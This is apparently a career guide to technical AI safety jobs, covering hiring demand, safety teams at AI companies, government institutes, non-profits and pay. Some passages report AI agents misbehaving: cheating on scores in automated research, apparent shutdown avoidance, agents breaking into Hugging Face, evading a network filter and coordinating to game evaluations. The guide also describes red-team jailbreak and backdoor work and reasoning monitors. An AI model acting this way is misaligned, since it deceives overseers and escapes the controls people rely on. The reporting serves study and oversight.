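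A shortage of supervisors makes employers very selective. A team with no time to train a newcomer will hire someone who can work almost independently from the start, and it has to be confident in its choice. The people MATS interviewed therefore trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references didn't help them much, because every professor praises their own students. Some interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

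Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimenting. MATS has not formally checked how its 2024 findings held up. John Teichman, who conducted the 2025 interviews, thinks the three types still make sense and that employers increasingly want a mixture of Iterator and Connector.

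In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations in the field, and their answers seem much more encouraging (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Several said that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety for many jobs from one course or fellowship. They excluded technical research jobs, so this is better news for engineers who want to manage operations than for those who want to do experiments. The leaders also strongly advised people to publish projects and writing so that employers can see what they can do.

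BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers mainly wanted people who could take charge of a project without much help. For an engineer, this might mean turning a vague request into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. Few people have five years' experience in AI safety, so employers would accept a strong record elsewhere from someone who cared about the risks. These organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so they had another reason to look for motivation. BlueDot also says that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context and recommends its own course as the remedy, so that part of its advice is best treated as marketing.

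In the late 2025 interviews, the 80,000 Hours survey and BlueDot's conversations, managers said they want initiative and the ability to work independently. These sources are not entirely separate, because the three organisations behind them know many of the same employers. Nobody compared what the managers said with the people they went on to hire.

### Management, operations and security

A team with money and good candidates may still be unable to grow if it has nobody to manage new hires. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the 2024 study's emphasis on Iterators because the team considered managers its most important vacancy. MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A team's most urgent need can therefore be a manager, even if it needs far more Iterators in total.

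80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, lists research managers among the hardest people to find. They need management experience and some familiarity with the research, but many don't need to be great researchers. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. 80,000 Hours suggests that the shortage is partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research rather than manage it. The article draws heavily on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also edited both MATS studies, although 80,000 Hours says other leaders report the same thing.

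Safety organisations also want executives. 80,000 Hours thinks that somebody who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could be very useful, even with little direct experience of AI. In Barnes's survey, leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, who need a mix of organisation-building skills. The leaders also struggled to find people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

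Programme management jobs in AI safety are rarely first jobs. Google DeepMind asks for at least eight years' experience for its *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* role. The manager keeps safety projects moving across several groups that work on Gemini, often without direct authority over them, and also leads a team of other programme managers. A software engineer who has spent years getting separate teams to agree on a release may be better prepared for this job than for a research post.

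Strong opinions about research can be a disadvantage in such jobs. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with research vision often seemed less willing to compromise. These organisations already had founders who supplied the vision, so they preferred candidates who worked well with others and knew something about AI safety.

The demand for security specialists is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours says there is a lot of funding for people starting new organisations, especially interpretability or security companies. But this funding does not guarantee jobs for employees, and security specialists are not on Barnes's list of the hardest people to find. Anthropic was already advertising for security engineers in 2021, when Andy Jones said it most wanted excellent software engineers with some deep experience that the team lacked. A security engineer fits that description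 well, and may not need to become a machine learning researcher first.

### How automation changes what employers ask of juniors

80,000 Hours expects experienced managers to become more important as people delegate more work to AI, because somebody has to check what the AI produces. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers use these agents much more effectively because they can spot badly designed code and explain how to fix it. Juniors are at a disadvantage because they are more likely to accept the code as it is, and then somebody has to rewrite it.

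The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks. They thought research judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more.

An August 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much of a research project agents can already do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next.

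A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from each problem's three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. This mean is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on a single test. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

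For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also reports a smaller difference between the best methods for deception, with the agents' best doing 20% better than the best human proposal.

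Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. The human researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents could learn from each failure. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as an argument for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people then refining those methods.

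Good research taste may not be enough to keep a researcher employed. Chen and colleagues started 30 more runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of starting point made no clear difference, at least on problems that already had good benchmarks.

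People still had to decide what to measure. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. In an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. A junior who can tell whether a benchmark measures deception may therefore be more useful than one who can only write the code to run it.

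Someone also has to check the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Unintended mistakes may be harder to catch than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents share training data and ways of working, so many of them can make the same mistake. If several agents agree on a question that has no reliable benchmark, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

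It is less clear how juniors will learn to spot such mistakes. In 2024 yams and colleagues wrote that Iterators develop taste by working through many experiments, but agents can now run a lot of these. Supervising agents may teach the same judgement, but employers have had little time to find out. Until then, a beginner who uses an agent on a project would be wise to run some of the experiments without it and record the errors they find in its work.

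## Safety teams inside AI companies

A frontier AI company usually divides its safety work among several teams, so applicants choose a team as well as an employer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 teams at Anthropic, including one that studies models' internals and one that studies whether models deserve moral concern. Candidates for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role pick the teams they would like to join on the application form, and the company does not proceed with an application if none of those teams has a vacancy.

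Safety teams make up a small share of staff at AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Around 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Such counts depend heavily on which jobs qualify as safety work, and Mentat notes that Olson's count has no clear definition. Arb Research similarly estimates that safety staff make up under 5% of employees at each of these four companies and Meta.

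### Google DeepMind

Farquhar and Shah's July 2026 notice is for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. The team is flexible about location but expects most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London. The notice doesn't state the pay or the team's size.

The work has changed a good deal in two years. The team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day safety problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they now expect current models to resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research. If so, progress on aligning today's Gemini has a good chance of carrying over to those later models. A fairly new group called Deep Alignment looks for such projects and works with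 Gemini's developers to get them into the product.

The team also spends much of its time on monitoring. Shah and Farquhar argue that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning should learn something about what the model is doing on hard tasks, because the model needs the written steps to do them. Many researchers used to dismiss this reasoning as useless for monitoring because it often doesn't match how the model reached its answer, but Shah and Farquhar say the mismatch tends to occur on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. The team tested this argument in experiments and has helped Google's security staff add monitors to the AI agents that Google uses internally. It is also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

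Some projects investigate why a model behaved as it did. When one model appeared to be protecting itself from shutdown, researchers on the team found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. They also build "honeypot" evaluations, which give a model an opportunity for sabotage. These use real situations from the model's deployment, which it is less likely to recognise as tests.

In its 2025 hiring post, which the 2026 notice still recommends, Google DeepMind said that members of its safety team could mostly work on what they liked if they found enough collaborators and convinced Shah that the project could plausibly reduce the risk. Shah guessed that his views determined about half of the team's priorities.

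Farquhar and Shah want self-starters who can make decisions under uncertainty and who put the team's needs before their own. They also describe the team's outlook so that candidates can judge whether they share it. The team would rather produce evidence that settles factual disagreements than demonstrations that argue for a position, and it concentrates on systems more capable than today's. Farquhar and Shah admit that this focus on future systems probably made them late to some useful work on current models. Someone who mainly wants to warn the public about current dangers would probably be happier elsewhere.

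Applicants submit a CV and, ideally, a short note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. A person reads the note, and Farquhar and Shah ask applicants to write bluntly and give their real reasons. Those who pass have a short screening interview designed so that practice helps little. A fairly small number then have about four remote interviews on different topics, and very few reach the final interviews, which match candidates with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

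### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Alignment Science team runs experiments on the risks of powerful future systems. In one typical project, researchers train a language model to bypass the company's safety techniques and then measure how well it succeeds. Others build tools for testing new jailbreaks, or run experiments that inform the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on which safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. A related team, which advertises under the title Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, trains models to be more honest and to reason better about moral questions.

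For the Alignment Science post, Anthropic looks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety work. Published papers help. The company says candidates need no formal credentials, though it requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. It interviews in Python and expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in the office. It cannot sponsor visas for every role or candidate, but promises to make every reasonable effort to get one for anyone it offers a job. Anthropic also recruits for Alignment Science in London (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, 2026).

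OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role is open to people with no previous safety or alignment experience, including those who only recently decided that the subject matters. Applicants need a strong record in research engineering, machine learning engineering, quantitative research or applied work on models. The team studies incidents in which agents caused harm or nearly did, and turns them into training that should prevent similar ones. It also measures whether the training worked and builds oversight tools that can stop harmful actions. The job is in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office.

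OpenAI also has a Preparedness team, which monitors and predicts dangerous capabilities and tries to have safeguards ready before they are needed, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. Its misalignment research team wants senior researchers who can attack OpenAI's models and safeguards until they fail, then work out why.

A machine learning engineer who is new to safety may have a better chance with OpenAI's agent team than with Google DeepMind's, where interviewers look for a considered view of the risks. But employers often choose people with more experience than the job advertisement requires.

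Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised these salaries, and both also offer equity, meaning a stake in the company:

| Company | Post | Location | Yearly salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research engineer or scientist, alignment science | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research engineer or scientist, alignment science | London | £250,000–£270,000 | February 2026 |
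| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment | San Francisco | $295,000–$500,000 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, agent safety | San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | September 2026 |

These figures date quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised the same San Francisco post at $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range rose by $160,000 in about six months. For comparison, the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours.

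### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

At other companies, safety work is often harder to locate. Arb Research reports that Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, although the company also has an alignment group at FAIR, its older research laboratory. Applicants may need to search for safety work at Meta under other job titles. Arb Research lists two teams at xAI, Applied Safety and Model Evaluation, and says they nominally focus on misuse.

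The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more critical of xAI and finds no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI an F. The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses, including whether it answers the Institute's survey, which xAI did not complete. Even so, two or three full-time staff, the number that Mentat attributes to Olson, would be a tiny team for a company that trains frontier models.

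Alibaba has the clearest division of safety work among the Chinese developers. One group handles safety within the team that builds its Qwen models, and the company's security team adds a second layer of safety work. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has built some of its safety research into its products and was the only Chinese company to complete the survey. DeepSeek got an F. None of the three has published a full safety framework, a document setting out which risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

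Arb Research thought in 2025 that Chinese companies often made no attempt to be safe, but that safety research at Chinese universities was growing. Someone who wants to do this work in China may find a university group more easily than a company team.

### What the job offers and what it costs

The main attraction of these teams is access to the company's resources. Google DeepMind's safety researchers can use its strongest models, information about how the company made them, and a lot of computing power. In 2025 Shah said that a lack of computing power was not holding up any of the team's projects. He estimated that increasing staff by a modest percentage would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage.

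For small experiments, this access can be a disadvantage. Shah said that Google makes everything "medium hard", so normally impossible things become possible and normally easy things take longer. A model that fits on a single chip is quicker to study with outside tools, which his team sometimes uses for early tests. A researcher whose best ideas need only small models may therefore work more slowly at a company and gain little in return.

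Company staff can also supervise outside researchers. In the year before the 2025 post, about ten members of Shah's team supervised some 50 of them, which led to around 25 papers. This can suit someone whose favourite project doesn't need a frontier company's resources.

Publication is less certain than at a university. Shah and Farquhar say that their team has not yet published its recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess their claims. The team has also not published most of its work on safeguards. According to Teal's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, one alignment job at OpenAI includes producing publishable research when the results advance the wider science, so plenty of other work could go unpublished. Someone who later wants an academic job could spend two productive years at a company and have few papers to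 show a hiring committee.

Safety researchers also work for businesses that are growing very fast. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the companies' vacancies in early March. Sales and related jobs had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research of all kinds made up 12% and 7%, respectively. These figures reflect hiring plans rather than the current workforce, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They suggest that safety researchers will have more and more colleagues in sales and related jobs.

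Equity gives the researcher a personal interest in the same sales. Someone with a large stake may find it harder to conclude that the company should delay a model. Employees also usually have to stay for a set period before they own the stake. The salary can have a similar effect on someone with a Bay Area mortgage.

Employees have limited control over how customers use what they build. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but have since lifted those bans. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. But when journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

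### The dispute over working at a frontier company

80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research but says the most important downside of this work is the risk of doing harm. People in the field disagree most sharply about this risk when the employer is a frontier AI company.

Those in favour argue that safety staff change what the company builds. For example, Gemini now uses Google DeepMind's probes, a type of classifier, to help detect misuse. Installing them was complicated because it affected many parts of Google's systems, so even an outside researcher who had invented the probes could not have installed them. Shah and Farquhar credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which their team helped to write, with getting people to start on such safeguards well before they were needed. However, Shah and Farquhar are describing their own team's achievements, and nobody can say how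 Gemini would have turned out without that team.

One of critics' two main objections is that safety teams lend credibility to a dangerous race. A company can point to its safety researchers when politicians or customers worry, whether or not it follows the researchers' advice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

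Shah answered an earlier version of this charge in 2025, arguing that DeepMind's founders cared about the safety of very advanced AI in 2010, when an interest in it could only harm their reputation. That is good evidence about the founders, but little evidence of why Google pays for a safety team today. His stronger argument is that publishing the Frontier Safety Framework required agreement from many parts of Google, and people who thought the risks were imaginary could have ignored the request.

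A company can weaken its safety framework after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The other objection is that safety work speeds up capabilities. OpenAI wants its agent safety researchers to reduce harmful actions while preserving the agents' ability to work on their own, and to collaborate with capabilities researchers. An agent that deletes fewer files by mistake is safer, but also easier to sell. The researcher's work prevents some accidents if OpenAI would have released the agent anyway, but it also brings the release forward if the agent was too unreliable to release without it. Candidates usually can't tell in advance which case is closer to the truth, and it may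 differ between projects on the same team.

### What events since 2023 suggest

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. *OpenAI Promised 20% of Its Computing Power to Combat the Most Dangerous Kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said the team never received that computing power. Leike now leads a team at Anthropic. By late 2025, Arb Research could not find a named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI.

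This is the critics' strongest example, because the company made a specific public promise and the team apparently had no way to enforce it. But OpenAI's other teams carried on and it has since hired for new ones, so the example does not show that the company stopped doing safety research. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in February 2026, when OpenAI closed its mission alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the six or seven members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. Researchers who join a company to work on one particular team may see that team closed.

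Several people also left on their own initiative in 2026. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the technology and that some had resigned in protest. One Anthropic researcher, however, left partly to write poetry. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

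A warning is more convincing when the person gave up equity to make it. But resignations are a poor measure of how much influence safety staff have, because researchers who win an argument inside the company generally stay, and outsiders may never hear about the argument.

The training pauses of August and September 2026 are better evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had been involved in similar incidents, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic,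 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

OpenAI had to pause work again within a month. On 20 September, an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

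These events are evidence that AI companies will sometimes pause work despite commercial pressure. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had supported a general pause in frontier development only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time, yet each then interrupted some of its own work without waiting for the others. These pauses were much narrower than a general pause, and they followed failures. They do not show that a safety researcher could have stopped the same training a month earlier by predicting the failure. Employees had called for slower development in a letter in July, before either company announced a pause, but the timing does not establish that the letter had any effect.

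There is reasonably good evidence that safety staff can improve particular products, but weaker evidence that they can stop a release their employer wants. Improving products may be enough reason to take a job. Someone who would accept only because they expect to be able to stop a dangerous model would benefit from first finding out who makes release decisions.

### Questions to ask before accepting

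Team-matching interviews are a good time to ask, because the interviewers will usually know the answers. It is harder to give a stock answer to a request for recent examples than to a question about policy.

- How much computing power can the team use without asking anyone, and has it ever lost some of it to a product launch? Superalignment's members had a public promise, and according to Kahn's sources it did not help them.
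- Who approves a paper, and how long does approval take? It is worth asking how many of last year's projects the team published, and whether it could publish a result that embarrassed the company.
- When did the team last object to a release, and what happened? At OpenAI, company leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.
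- How much of the team's time goes on the current product? Somebody who wants to study future systems could otherwise spend most of the year fixing this year's model.
- Could people outside the company do this project just as well? If so, the candidate may be able to do it at a university or non-profit and publish everything.
- What may employees say in public, both now and after they leave? The Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. Candidates should read any such clause before signing, and check when their equity vests and whether they could lose it by speaking out.
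- How often has the team changed its manager or its purpose in the past two years, and where did the people who left go?

A hiring manager may not be free to answer all of these questions. Former team members often can, and they aren't trying to fill the position.

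## Government institutes, non-profits and start-ups

Researchers can also work on frontier models without joining the companies that train them. Governments employ people to assess what new models can do, non-profits test models and study ways to make them safer, and start-ups sell safety and security tools. None of these employers has a frontier model to launch, so their researchers have less commercial reason to play down a bad result. But they often need a company's permission to study a model before release, and government pay is far below what frontier companies offer.

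### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports having over 100 technical staff. They can test several frontier models before their public release. They cannot make a company fix what they find, but companies do seem to listen. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered.

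A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Security Institute advertised for engineers and scientists in its *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed on 30 September 2026. Engineers write the code for large experiments, while scientists choose the research questions and are responsible for the conclusions. Staff can alternate between the two roles. A project might involve writing software that generates new jailbreaks, or planting a backdoor in a model's training data to test whether a defence detects it. The institute looks for hands-on research experience with language models, papers at leading conferences and clean research code, but it doesn't expect candidates to meet every criterion.

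Most offers for this post are between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on experience. The salary combines a civil service base with a "technical allowance", and the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At the top level the base is £74,605, so the employer contributes about £21,600, or 15% of the full salary. Candidates may go through six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders.

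The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules. Not every role needs security vetting, but where it is needed, it can be a bigger obstacle than nationality for recent arrivals to the UK. The misuse team strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. The highest clearance usually requires ten or more.

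The institute is well funded for this field. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October. Even so, its careers page listed no open research posts on 23 November, only one for a workplace technology engineer. The institute had closed applications for a model transparency role on 7 June and for a societal impacts role two weeks later. Vacancies seem to come in bursts, and new funding may take months to create jobs, so interested engineers may need to check the page regularly.

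### The US centre

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller and less stable. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It makes voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and looks for backdoors in systems from rival countries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

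CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. The British institute has almost six times that total and more than three times the staff. IFP, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for what the centre has to do. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

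The centre has trouble competing for staff. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which argues for more technical capacity in government. That is less than the lowest salary in OpenAI's June advertisement for an alignment researcher. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". Researchers who expect to return to industry may find a lower salary easier to accept for a few years than for a whole career.

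NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, invites software engineers, AI research engineers, research scientists, and specialists in cybersecurity and biology. They can join as federal employees or guest researchers, or collaborate through a non-profit. CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington. The invitation does not mention salaries or citizenship, so anyone without a US passport may want to ask about eligibility before applying.

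Politics has disrupted the centre's work this year. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House.

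Supporters of this change think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. A researcher could still learn a lot there, since its technical staff have an excellent reputation. Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in July. But anyone who needs publications for their next job should ask what they would be allowed to publish.

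### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can enforce the law, unlike the British and American institutes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from frontier companies, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A technical specialist there may therefore spend more time checking whether a company's own tests justify its claims than inventing new tests.

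The unit responsible for the most capable models is small, with 36 people according to Stan and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on one by Politico. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people, who may be the same team. Tportal also reports that the unit struggled to recruit and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

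In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited technology specialists and others to register for about 40 more contract jobs during 2027, all to enforce the AI Act. It may postpone or cancel them because the EU has not settled the budget. In a December 2024 call, the Commission required EU citizenship and offered one-year contracts that it could extend to six years in total.

The specialists' grade does not pay much by technology industry standards. The Joint Research Centre (2026), another part of the Commission, advertised a finance job in that grade with a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or roughly €53,000 to €77,000 a year. Staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive an allowance for moving abroad, so their take-home pay compares better with industry pay than their basic salary does.

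### Independent evaluators and other non-profits

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known independent evaluators. METR measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and also investigates incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR examined what they had written and done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An engineer on such a project needs to search a very large record efficiently and not settle for the first plausible explanation.

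Apollo mainly studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Redwood Research, which published its own report on the Hugging Face attack, works on ways to control unsafe models. FAR.AI does a wider range of safety research, holds events and runs FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. Transluce studies models' internals and builds tools that others can use to inspect them.

These organisations are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 full-time equivalents at METR, 19 at Apollo, 15 each at FAR.AI and Transluce, and 10 at Redwood. These figures are year-old educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They still give a fair idea of the odds of being hired, because an organisation with ten people may recruit only once or twice a year.

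It also has nobody to spare for long training. But MATS found that mid-sized teams also need managers and organisers, so a software engineer who has led projects may have more to offer Apollo or FAR.AI than programming alone.

Donors pay for much of this work, which protects non-profits from commercial pressure but makes their income uncertain. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes three rounds of advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, on which organisations to support. In 2021 he struggled to find good applicants. By 2025 there were more good applicants than the fund could afford to support, and many were growing too large for it to fund.

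Zvi expects a lot of new donations as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic become able to sell their shares. This money could pay for many research posts, but an evaluator would have a conflict of interest if its donors owned stock in the companies it was testing. Candidates should ask a non-profit who its largest donors are.

### Start-ups, and what the different employers pay

Start-ups hope that customers will pay for safety. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* makes the case by comparing AI safety with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. Businesses buy security because they need customers to trust them, and that security has helped the internet economy grow. If AI follows the same pattern, founders can make money by building safeguards that protect the public.

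The commercial case for safety start-ups is strongest for problems that customers already have. A bank will pay to stop prompt injection if attackers could use it to steal money, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether some future model might resist shutdown. Gray Swan AI, Lakera and Virtue AI all work on AI security, where demand is easiest to see. Other start-ups, such as Goodfire, sell interpretability. An applicant who cares mainly about long-term risks may want to ask how much of the job is research and how much is fixing customers' problems.

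Pay differs enormously, even for similar technical skills in one city. These are three London advertisements:

| Employer | Type | Post | Yearly salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Non-profit | Research engineer, cyber resilience | £45,505–£51,241 | September 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | Government | Research engineer or scientist, misuse | £65,000–£145,000 | September 2026 |
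| Anthropic | Company | Research engineer or scientist, alignment science | £250,000–£270,000 | February 2026 |

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity, but it gets much of its money from the government, and its fixed-term post is about protecting power stations and similar infrastructure. The salary for that post is a poor guide to pay at METR or Redwood, which compete with much richer employers for staff in the Bay Area. Anthropic is no longer a start-up. A small start-up will usually offer a lower salary than Anthropic and make up some of the difference in equity, which may prove worthless. The safest way to judge such an offer is to ask whether the salary alone would be enough.

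The British institute's lowest salary is almost £14,000 above the top of the Turing Institute's range, because the technical allowance lets it pay far more than the normal civil service scale. But an engineer who takes its highest offer still earns at least £105,000 a year less than they would at Anthropic, before counting equity.

### Will outside testing create more jobs?

Companies and lawmakers have recently promised far more outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who would come from independent organisations and work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors. The administration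 has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

Illinois law will require audits from 2028, while California has opted for a registry of auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find, but it creates work for them only if companies have a reason to hire one. In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would require frontier AI companies to have a licensed auditor, though the companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, the full bill has almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so it is too early to plan a career around it.

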